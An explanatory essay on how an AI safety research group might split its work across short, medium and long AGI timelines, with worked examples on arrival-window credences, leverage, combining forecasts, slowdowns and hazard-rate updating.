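# Dividing AI safety research effort between short, medium and long AGI timelines

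## The decision and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people can. AI safety research aims to prevent such systems from causing a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. People in the field call their estimates of the date "timelines", which are short if they expect AGI within a few years and long if they expect it to take a decade or more. The date matters for planning because research takes time and because research on today's systems becomes outdated. Dividing safety work between early and late arrival is therefore a choice under uncertainty. There is a small literature on it, mostly by people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

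Suppose a research group with a dozen people and enough money for one programme is choosing in January 2027. It can spend three years testing today's models for dangerous behaviour. It can build a research agenda, say on why trained systems acquire the goals they do, that will mature in about six years. Or it can train people for a field that will produce results after ten. If AGI arrives in 2028, only the testing will have produced anything. If AGI arrives in 2040, the models the group tested will be obsolete, while the people it trained could be running the field. Ranking these programmes therefore requires some assumption about when AGI will arrive.

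A group that waits for the date of AGI to become clearer carries on with whatever it was doing before, so in effect it has picked a programme without arguing for it. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses remain. A July 2026 interview with him, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake.

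The forecasts of 2026 support his view so far. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to outdo human AI researchers at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given that only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The date is still unclear if they are wrong, and if they are right, it became clear only about a year ahead, far too late to start a six-year agenda.

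### The terms

A *milestone* is the event whose date someone is forecasting. It has to be defined first, because a date for "AGI" means little until we know what counts as AGI. One example is the automated coder, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, and AI that beats top experts at virtually every task is later still. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because plans should have their effect before that point. A commenter objected that nobody will agree on when the world has reached such a milestone. Ord replied that a precise milestone only moves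 the problem, since you then need another forecast of how that event relates to the deadline you care about. That seems right for planning, though a vague milestone makes it harder to check afterwards who forecast well.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to AGI arriving in a stated period. Someone who thinks AGI has about a 35% chance of arriving in 2027–2029 has a credence of about 0.35 in that period.

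*Leverage* is the expected good that a unit of effort does, given that AGI arrives in a stated period. Suppose that one researcher-year of testing does 10 units of good if AGI arrives in 2027–2029 and 4 units if it arrives in 2030–2036. (A unit of good can be anything, such as a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe, as long as it is the same for every project.) The definition follows Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that sets aside how likely each scenario is. A person can believe that AGI will probably come soon without believing that our work counts for most if it does, and vice versa. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, complains that likelihood has had far more attention than leverage, and the volume of published forecasts suggests that he has a point.

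*Transfer* is the share of a project's value that survives if AGI arrives in a different period from the one the project aimed at. In the testing example, value falls from 10 to 4 if AGI arrives in 2030–2036 instead of 2027–2029, so transfer is 0.4. People disagree about how large transfer is. One commenter on *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones, and less well in the other direction. That difference would be a reason to aim at short timelines, but the claim is based on judgement, not measurement.

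*Expected value* puts credence and leverage together. For each period, multiply the credence by the good done in that period, then add up the results:

EV = p(short) × L(short) + p(medium) × L(medium) + p(long) × L(long)

If short, medium and long timelines have credences of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and a researcher-year of testing is worth 10, 4 and 0 in them respectively, its expected value is 3.5 + 1.4 + 0 = 4.9. The group may choose the programme with the highest expected value and still regret the choice. The July interview with Ord also describes choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximise impact as a mistake.

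*Marginal value* is the extra expected value from one more unit of effort, given all the effort others will make. If nineteen groups already test current models and nobody trains newcomers, a twentieth testing group may add less than a first group that trains newcomers, even if testing as a whole has done far more good. A group deciding what to do next should consider marginal value, because averages over a whole field can mislead it badly.

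### Arrival windows and useful periods

An *arrival window* is a period in which AGI might arrive. The example used in the later calculations has three: short (2027–2029), medium (2030–2036) and long (2037 or later, including never), with credences of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The numbers are illustrative. Lifland and colleagues would put more credence on the short window, and Ord, whose median is 2038, would put much less. The windows must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that the credences sum to one. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) left out the case where AI takes more than about seventy years, reasoning that current work probably matters less there. That omission is harmless when comparing two windows with each other, but a full set of credences must include that case and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

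Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. The forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% across all later terms. This set is well formed because the terms don't overlap and the probabilities sum to 100%.

Many discussions instead use the wording "by" a certain year, which is easy to misuse. Forethought's three scenarios, for example, are full automation of AI research "by the end of" 2027, 2035 and 2045. Read literally, these overlap, because a world where this happens in 2027 is also one where it happens by 2035 and by 2045. The overlap causes no problem in Forethought's note, because the descriptions make clear that the scenarios are meant as separate cases and the note attaches no probabilities to them. But anyone who assigns probabilities to scenarios worded this way will count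 the early worlds more than once.

Here is what that does to the running example. Take "by 2030" and "by 2037" to mean before the start of those years. The credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.35. The credence in AGI by 2037 is 0.70, because it includes the same 0.35 again. Add 0.30 for everything later and the total is 1.35. Now compare testing, worth 10, 4 and 0 in the three windows, with the six-year agenda, and suppose that the agenda is worth 0, 8 and 6. (The 8 is an average over the medium window, since the agenda is not ready until 2033.)

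| | Short | Medium | Long | Testing | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| "By 2030", "by 2037", later | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

The double count makes both programmes look better than they are and reverses their order. Dividing everything by 1.35, so that the weights sum to one, still leaves the agenda ahead, 5.5 to 4.7, because the medium window still has twice the weight of the short one. Subtracting 0.35 from 0.70 corrects the error and leaves 0.35 for arrival between 2030 and 2036.

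A project's *useful period* is the span of AGI arrival dates for which the work would be finished in time and still relevant. Testing yields results from its first months, and we assume its methods stay usable until the end of 2034, by which time the models have changed too much. The agenda is ready at the start of 2033, and the training is useful from 2037. If we spread the medium window's probability of 0.35 evenly, at 0.05 a year, we can calculate the chance that AGI arrives during each programme's useful period.

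| Programme | Useful period | Chance that AGI arrives in it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing today's models | 2027–2034 | 0.60 |
| Six-year agenda | 2033 onward | 0.50 |
| Training people | 2037 onward | 0.30 |

These figures sum to 1.40, which is not an error this time, because they are answers to three separate questions. If AGI arrives in 2034, the testing and the agenda both help; if it arrives in 2040, the agenda and the training do. It would be a mistake to treat the figures as credences in three rival scenarios. The last two are also slightly too high, because the long window includes the case where AGI never comes.

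The table also shows that if the group delays the agenda by two years, so that it is ready in 2035 instead of 2033, the chance that it is ready in time drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Waiting is worthwhile only if two years of thinking improve the group's choice enough to make up for that drop.

A project's value depends only partly on whether it has an impact in time, though. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. He adds that direct work may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of being late. The 80% accounts only for timing, and whether to write the book also depends on what else the author could do with those five years.

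### Three kinds of policy

Once the group has credences and leverages, it has to decide how to act on them. It could commit to one window, keep a fixed mix across windows, or follow a plan that changes over time.

The case for committing to one timeline window seemed unusually strong in late 2026. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028 unless someone slows development down. He tells most nontechnical safety people to drop plans that would only help later and to work for a pause, or for much slower development, within six to twelve months. Commitment brings focus, and it may be correct if one window has both high credence and high leverage, but it provides no hedge. Under the presidential-term forecast above, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

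A fixed mix gives each window a constant share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt leans towards separate efforts aimed at early and late arrival over one strategy that tries to handle both, and EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* also favours a mixture for a community. The community can maintain this mix even if each person works on only one window. Delaney points out that staff at frontier AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold identical credences. The weakness of a fixed mix is that it doesn't adjust as time passes, so in 2031 it would still assign effort to work aimed at 2027–2029.

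A *time-phased policy* specifies what to work on in each period if AGI has not yet arrived, and what evidence would change the plan. The group might test models through 2029 while two of its people start the agenda on the side, then move most of its staff to the agenda in January 2030 if there is still no AGI, or sooner if the leading developers agree to a long pause. The early start by two people matters because an agenda begun from nothing in 2030 would not mature until 2036, when the medium window closes.

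Delaney gives a reason to do short-timeline work first: if timelines turn out long, there is time to switch away from it, whereas a switch in the other direction may come too late. But he makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of sequential steps and can't be rushed at the end. Forethought agrees that some long-timeline work would suffer from delay. A policy of simply doing urgent work now and slow work later would therefore start some of the slow work too late.

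Such a policy also needs checkpoints, which are harder to write than they look. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on AI doom if the situation in 2028 "feels basically like it does today". Naming the year in advance was a good idea, but Valentine admits to not knowing how to define the condition precisely, and two people could look at the same world in 2028 and disagree about whether it had been met.

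### Where the question came from

In 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explained why an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another, and sketched career advice that would shift over time from building a movement to specialist technical research. A year later, Cotton-Barratt argued that the possibility of AGI arriving soon might deserve more effort than its probability alone suggests, since only people working today can prepare for it. By "soon" he meant within twenty years, which covers our short window and nearly all of the medium one. Models from 2021–2022, including *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), treated the problem as one of when to spend money. The debate revived in 2026 with Forethought's note in January and Ord's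 case for planning across the whole range of possible dates, and by November Jurkovic was measuring time in months.

### The order of the steps

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Fix the milestone and put a credence on each arrival window.
2. Work out how those credences should change with each year that passes without AGI.
3. Estimate leverage: what a unit of each kind of work is worth in each window, including what transfers.
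4. Multiply, add up, and compare the expected values.
5. Divide the effort by marginal value, since the best programme on paper gets less attractive as people pile into it.
6. Plan the sequence, with dates and evidence for switching.
7. Run the whole thing again with the credences of people who disagree with you.

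## Setting a probability for each arrival window

### Choosing the milestone

People often mean different things by "AI timelines". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six, including the date a company builds a system with particular abilities, the date AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. All six are worth forecasting, but a research group choosing its work needs a deadline, the date by which the work must have had its effect.

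Ord's deadline is transformative AI. His examples of it in *Broad timelines* include AI becoming able to take over, a doubling of technological progress, and half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. A commenter objected that this milestone was too vague and that these events could happen at quite different times. Ord agreed that they could, but still preferred them to a precise definition such as the date when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. That date is easier to check, but it depends heavily on the last few jobs, some of which we may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs have no bearing on when alignment research needs to be finished. A group can avoid most of this problem by using Ord's deadline for planning and a more precise milestone for scoring its forecasts.

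The deadline also depends on the type of research. Lifland and colleagues warn that people will be in an extremely bad position if a company uses an AI researcher with the wrong aims to build its successors. Research meant to make the first automated researcher trustworthy therefore has to be ready by the time AI research is automated, even if AI able to take over comes years later.

A large part of the dispute is whether AI that beats top experts at everything would come years after AI that does all AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo predicted that many limitations of current AI will disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think that AI which beats top experts at everything will also need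 things from outside AI research, such as data from other fields. If they are right, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is of little use for estimating how long the remaining step will take.

Turning a forecast of an early milestone into a forecast of a later one requires adding the lag between them, which is itself uncertain. In the second half of 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI. Their median for the time from then to superintelligence was 28 months, with a 25% chance of less than about 8 months and a 25% chance of more than 117.

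If the first milestone were certain to arrive in September 2027, superintelligence would have a 25% chance of arriving by May 2028, 50% by January 2030 and 75% by June 2037. Even with the first date known, about half the probability of superintelligence would fall in our short window, a quarter in the medium window and a quarter in the long one. Adding only the median lag would give a single date, January 2030, and omit this spread.

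### From a distribution to three windows

Forecasters usually publish a curve, a median or a range, and the group needs three numbers. The easiest way to get them is through the cumulative curve, F(t), which is the probability that AGI has arrived by date t. It starts near zero, never falls, and levels off below 100% if AGI might never come. The credence in a window is the rise of the curve across that window:

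p(short) = F(start of 2030)

p(medium) = F(start of 2037) − F(start of 2030)

p(long) = 1 − F(start of 2037)

The last line automatically includes "never", because it takes everything the curve has not reached by 2037.

Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by presidential term, into shares of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24%. Adding these shares in order gives points on the cumulative curve.

| Date | Chance that AGI has arrived |
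|---|---|
| January 2029 (end of the current term) | 28% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |

The third point falls almost exactly on the boundary between our medium and long windows, so the long window gets 0.24. The other boundary, the start of 2030, is about a year into the next term. If we spread that term's 35% evenly over four years, the curve reaches about 36% at that boundary.

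An even spread can't be right, because it would put the median in the middle of 2031, and Kokotajlo's median was 2030. His curve peaks in 2028 and declines afterwards, so 2029 must get more than a quarter of the term's probability. Giving it 12 points instead of 8 brings the cumulative probability to 40% at the start of 2030 and makes the credences about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. With only a few published points, the second decimal is guesswork, but a median or a peak is often enough to catch a bad interpolation.

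Kokotajlo's figures are forecasts of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Ord uses them as chances of transformative AI. This is reasonable if transformative AI would quickly follow expert-level AI, which Kokotajlo believes and Tadepalli's long-timeline forecasters do not.

### Forecasts in 2026

The same method works for other forecasters. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. That puts 10% of his probability before about 2029 and another 10% after about 2126. He also gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, so the curve reaches 20% in early 2031.

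Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known people with long timelines. When Ord was writing, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In November 2026, Patel reported that Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and that he put about 20% on an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that above 50%. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient, without more computing power, for long enough to fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give that a high probability. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge.

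In early December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030. A few months earlier it was November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. To count, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, according to the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. An AI could plausibly pass well before it was able to take over the world, so a group using Ord's deadline should move some of this probability later.

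| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | General AI, by set tests | November 2030 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

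The window credences are interpolated from the points these forecasters published. Erdil's row is the roughest because it combines his 20% for superhuman AI with his median for a different milestone. Even so, he seems to put more probability on the short window than Ord does, although his median is later. He expects AGI to take a long time unless an intelligence explosion happens soon, so no single number summarizes his forecast well.

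A large expert panel expects AGI later than anyone in the table. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional (the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so our short and medium windows would share less than 0.20 and the long window would get more than 0.80.

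A plan made in 2027 should give little weight to surveys from before 2025, because forecasts can change a lot in one year. Ord cites two surveys of AI researchers in which the expected time until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

### Combining forecasters

A group that finds several forecasters credible can mix them. It gives each forecaster a weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each window:

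p(window) = w₁ × p₁(window) + w₂ × p₂(window) + …

An equal mixture of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts gives the short window a probability of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275, the medium window 0.33 and the long window 0.395. Giving Kokotajlo three times as much weight as Ord changes these to about 0.34, 0.345 and 0.32. The short window's probability rises by about six percentage points, which is less than one might expect from many of the arguments about whom to believe.

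It is important to average the probabilities and not the dates. Suppose that one forecaster's distribution centres on 2030 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and another's centres on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6. Averaging the dates gives 2035 and, if we average the spreads as well, a standard deviation of 5 years. That describes someone fairly confident in the mid-2030s, which neither forecaster is. The mixture also has its mean at 2035, but its spread has two sources:

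variance of the mixture = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term is (16 + 36) ÷ 2 = 26. The second is 25, because each mean is 5 years from 2035. The total variance is 51, so the standard deviation is about 7.1 years. Here the mixture is wider than either of its members. In general, a mixture's variance is at least the average of its members' variances, and the two are equal only if all the means coincide.

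Real experts' forecasts are much like this example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, averaged over all its questions about AI, about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same holds for arrival dates, adopting a typical expert's distribution leaves out about half the variance.

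### How far to defer

The group has to decide how much weight to give each view, including its own. Ord argues that a narrow forecast is hard to justify when so many smart and informed people disagree with it. You would have to think it very unlikely that some of your peers see the matter more clearly than you do, and he thinks that happens about half the time. Those who disagree also come from different fields and have evidence that no single person is in a good position to judge. This is a strong argument against giving anyone a weight near one, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the same weight.

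Track records are one reason to give forecasters unequal weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

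The expert panel with the 2050 median shows the same tendency. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result for AI was completing software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR, which runs this test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the expected rise had come in under three weeks.

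That seems a good reason to put less weight on the panel, though not to ignore it. Eighteen months of fast progress will make anyone who tends to predict fast progress look accurate, whether or not they understand what limits AI in the long run. A forecaster can correctly predict how AI does on software tasks in 2026 and still misjudge whether AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

Deference also goes wrong when people do it informally. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between Tsvi and a researcher called Abram, who said that his median time to superintelligence was decades after talking to Tsvi and single-digit years after talking to Kokotajlo. During the written exchange, his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 fell from 50% to about 30%. Some of that was surely a response to good arguments. But someone whose forecast depends on their last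 conversation is giving nearly all the weight to one person at a time. Abram could have written down a weight for each camp and changed it only when an argument or a result justified the change, which would have kept his plans stable between conversations.

Forecasters who agree may also be relying on the same evidence. Lifland's co-authors all revised their forecasts in November 2026, and the same METR report influenced them most. Treating their forecasts as independent would count that report several times, so it makes more sense to give the group a single weight and divide it among the members. A similar problem arises when forecasters defer to one another before publishing. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to limit this by usually stating probabilities closer to what they believed before deferring to anyone. This helps people who are building mixtures, because they can then do the deferring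 themselves and do it only once.

### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

Many forecasts are conditional. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Kokotajlo attached a similar condition to his warning that people will probably lose control within a couple of years. A research group needs the unconditional probability, which accounts for the chance that governments or companies slow AI down and so give the group's work more time to produce useful results.

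By late 2026 there were serious proposals to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Earlier that year the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario suggests how long a successful slowdown might last, but not how likely one is, because the group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction.

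To make the adjustment, we start with the credences that assume no slowdown. For each window, we then estimate how likely a slowdown is if AGI would otherwise arrive then, and where the delayed arrivals would land. For example, we might start with credences of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for the short, medium and long windows. We assume that if AGI is on course for 2027–2029, there is a 30% chance that a slowdown pushes it past the end of 2029. That removes 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 from the short window. We also assume that two thirds of the delayed arrivals land in the medium window and one third in the long one, and we ignore slowdowns that start later.

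| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no slowdown | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moved by a slowdown | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| All things considered | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The bottom row shows the credences for the running example. We invented the inputs to show the method, and readers who think a slowdown is hopeless or nearly certain can substitute their own.

The length of the delay matters as much as its probability. A three-month pause would move only the arrivals due in the last quarter of 2029 out of the short window, a change hardly worth calculating. A ten-year delay, if it happened, would move every arrival out of that window.

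Working from each window separately, instead of moving the whole curve to the right, also accounts for a slowdown being more likely when AGI looks close. Companies and governments have much less reason to stop if AI progress has stalled and AGI isn't expected until 2045.

Applying this correction to a forecast that already includes it would be a mistake. The Metaculus question is about when general AI will arrive, whatever governments do, and Metaculus users list strong American regulation among the factors that matter. Subtracting 15 points from their curve for regulation would count the same possibility twice. People working to bring about a slowdown should keep the conditional forecast as well as the final one, because they are trying to change the 30% figure.

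### Common errors

The first is planning for the median alone. If the medium window's probability is spread evenly, the median of the running credences falls at the start of 2033. A group that treated this as the arrival date would consider only the medium window, where the six-year agenda from the earlier example is worth 8 and testing is worth 4. It would judge the agenda twice as valuable as testing because it ignored the 65% chance that AGI arrives outside that window. Across all three windows, testing is worth slightly more than the agenda, 4.9 to 4.6.

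Treating the most likely period as certain is just as bad, and many people read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) that way. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail, its peak can come well before the point where arrival becomes more likely than not. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

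The most likely window also depends on where we draw the boundaries. In that same forecast, the most likely year falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one. Our short and medium windows have equal credence only because the medium window is more than twice as long, so the short window has a higher probability per year.

Leaving out "never" is easier to do by accident, because many published medians are conditional on AGI arriving but aren't labeled that way. The expert panel's median of 2050, for example, applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 on the panel's figures.

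The same mistake can distort the windows. Suppose the short, medium and long windows have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the 0.30 includes a 0.10 chance that AGI never comes. Someone who drops that 0.10 and rescales the rest to sum to one gets about 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. Every project aimed at early arrival then looks about 11% more valuable than it is.

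## Revising the probabilities when AGI has not arrived

The running credences of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 apply in January 2027. If there is still no AGI in January 2030, the short window has closed and its 0.35 must be divided between the other two. One formula for dividing it uses only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. But people will also have learned a great deal about AI in those three years, and that may well matter more.

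### The conditioning rule

Let T be the date when AGI arrives, and let F(t) be the cumulative curve as before. Suppose that date t comes and there is no AGI. We want the probability that it arrives between two later dates, a and b. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a < T ≤ b | T > t) = P(a < T ≤ b and T > t) / P(T > t)

If t ≤ a, every arrival between a and b also comes after t, so the condition "and T > t" changes nothing, and the top of the fraction is F(b) − F(a). The bottom is 1 − F(t). So

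P(a < T ≤ b | T > t) = [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(t)]

In other words, we cross out the outcomes that didn't happen and scale up the rest until they sum to one.

Kokotajlo's split by presidential term gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If the current term ends without AGI, dividing the other three shares by the remaining 72% gives about 49%, 18% and 33%. The next term's share rises only because the current term has been ruled out.

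In the running example, if 2029 ends without AGI, 0.65 of the original probability remains. The medium window's probability becomes 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 and the long window's becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.65 = 0.46. Their ratio is unchanged, so three years without AGI are not in themselves a reason to prefer long-window work to medium-window work. If 0.10 of the long window's original 0.30 was the chance that AGI never comes, that chance also rises, to about 0.15.

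The rule also works partway through a window, which is when a research group is likely to need it. Here are the updated credences at several dates, if we spread the probability evenly within the short and medium windows and learn only that AGI hasn't arrived.

| Date, with no AGI yet | Short | Medium | Long | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | start of 2033 |
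| January 2028 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.34 | early 2034 |
| January 2029 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 | spring 2035 |
| January 2030 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 | mid-2036 |

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. In the running example it is about 12% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, then 8% in 2030. The drop in 2030 is an artefact of spreading the probability evenly within each window. The general shape of the hazard rate still matters because it determines whether a year without AGI should make us expect a shorter or a longer wait.

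The simplest case is a constant hazard rate. If it is 10% every year, the chance of going n years without AGI is 0.9ⁿ and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 years. After five years without AGI, the expected wait is still another 10 years. This model would be reasonable if AGI needed one lucky insight that could come at any time, and if we already knew how likely that insight was each year.

If the hazard rate rises over time, the expected wait gets shorter as years pass without AGI. Suppose we are sure that AGI will arrive within ten years and is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that time. The median wait is 5 years. After four years without AGI, six are left and the median wait is 3. The hazard rate has risen from 10% to about 17%, and it reaches 100% in the tenth year. People should expect something like this if they think the remaining work is limited and researchers are getting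 through it, or if they think AI will speed up AI research.

With a heavy-tailed distribution, the expected remaining wait eventually grows as years pass without AGI. The usual example is the log-normal, where the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It suits someone whose estimate of the remaining work could be off by a large factor, not just by a few years. One such distribution has a median of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm.

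| Years passed without AGI | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining wait (years) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The expected remaining wait for AGI shortens at first, because very early arrival was unlikely anyway. After that, each further year without AGI makes it more plausible that building it is a big job. Ord's forecast has a long tail of this kind, and Kokotajlo's has some of it. The chance of AGI in each presidential term, given none before, is 28% in the current term, 49% in the next, and 35% (13 ÷ 37) in the one after.

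### Learning which model is right

A falling hazard rate doesn't mean that AGI is getting harder to build. It can also come from learning which of several models to believe. (A model here is a hypothesis about the hazard rate and not an AI system.)

Suppose we give equal weight to a fast model, with a hazard rate of 30% a year, and a slow model, with 3%. The chance of AGI in the first year is the average, 16.5%. The chance of three years without AGI is 0.7³ = 0.343 under the fast model and 0.97³ = 0.913 under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the fast model after three such years is

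0.5 × 0.343 / (0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.913) = 0.27

and the chance of AGI in the fourth year is 0.27 × 30% + 0.73 × 3%, or about 10%.

| Years without AGI | Weight on the fast model | Chance of AGI next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 34% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% |

The overall hazard rate fell because we came to think we were probably in the slow world, even though the rate within each model never changed.

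Other evidence changes the probabilities in the same way, and the calculation is easiest with odds. Each year without AGI multiplies the odds of fast against slow by 0.70 ÷ 0.97 = 0.72, which is weak evidence for the slow model. Suppose that in the first year we also see a result four times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one. The odds go from 1 to 0.72 × 4 = 2.9, the fast model's weight rises to 74%, and the chance of AGI next year rises from 16.5% to 23%. A result only 2.7 times as likely under the fast model would cancel out all three uneventful years.

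### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

Using only two rates, 30% and 3%, keeps the arithmetic simple, but the restriction is arbitrary. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered every possible rate when he asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with an unknown, constant chance p of success, and assumed beforehand that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

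For AGI, a trial is a year of research and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is

P(AGI next year | n failures) = 1 / (n + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) suggests remembering this by imagining one success and one failure before the count begins. If we count from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, there were 65 failures by 2021. Adding the imagined success and failure gives one success in 67 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2022 was 1/67, or 1.5%.

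But the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If a trial is a day instead of a year, the chance is 50% on the first day and more than 99% within the first year, which is even less plausible. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) rejected the plain rule mainly because of the 50% chance in the first year, which also affects the probabilities for later years and produced a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

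Davidson's generalisation lets us choose the starting point. The *first-trial probability*, f, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how fast failures pull us away from f. After n failures,

P(AGI next year | n failures) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where f = 1/2 and v = 1. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. More virtual successes mean we were more certain of the difficulty to begin with, so failures change our estimate less.

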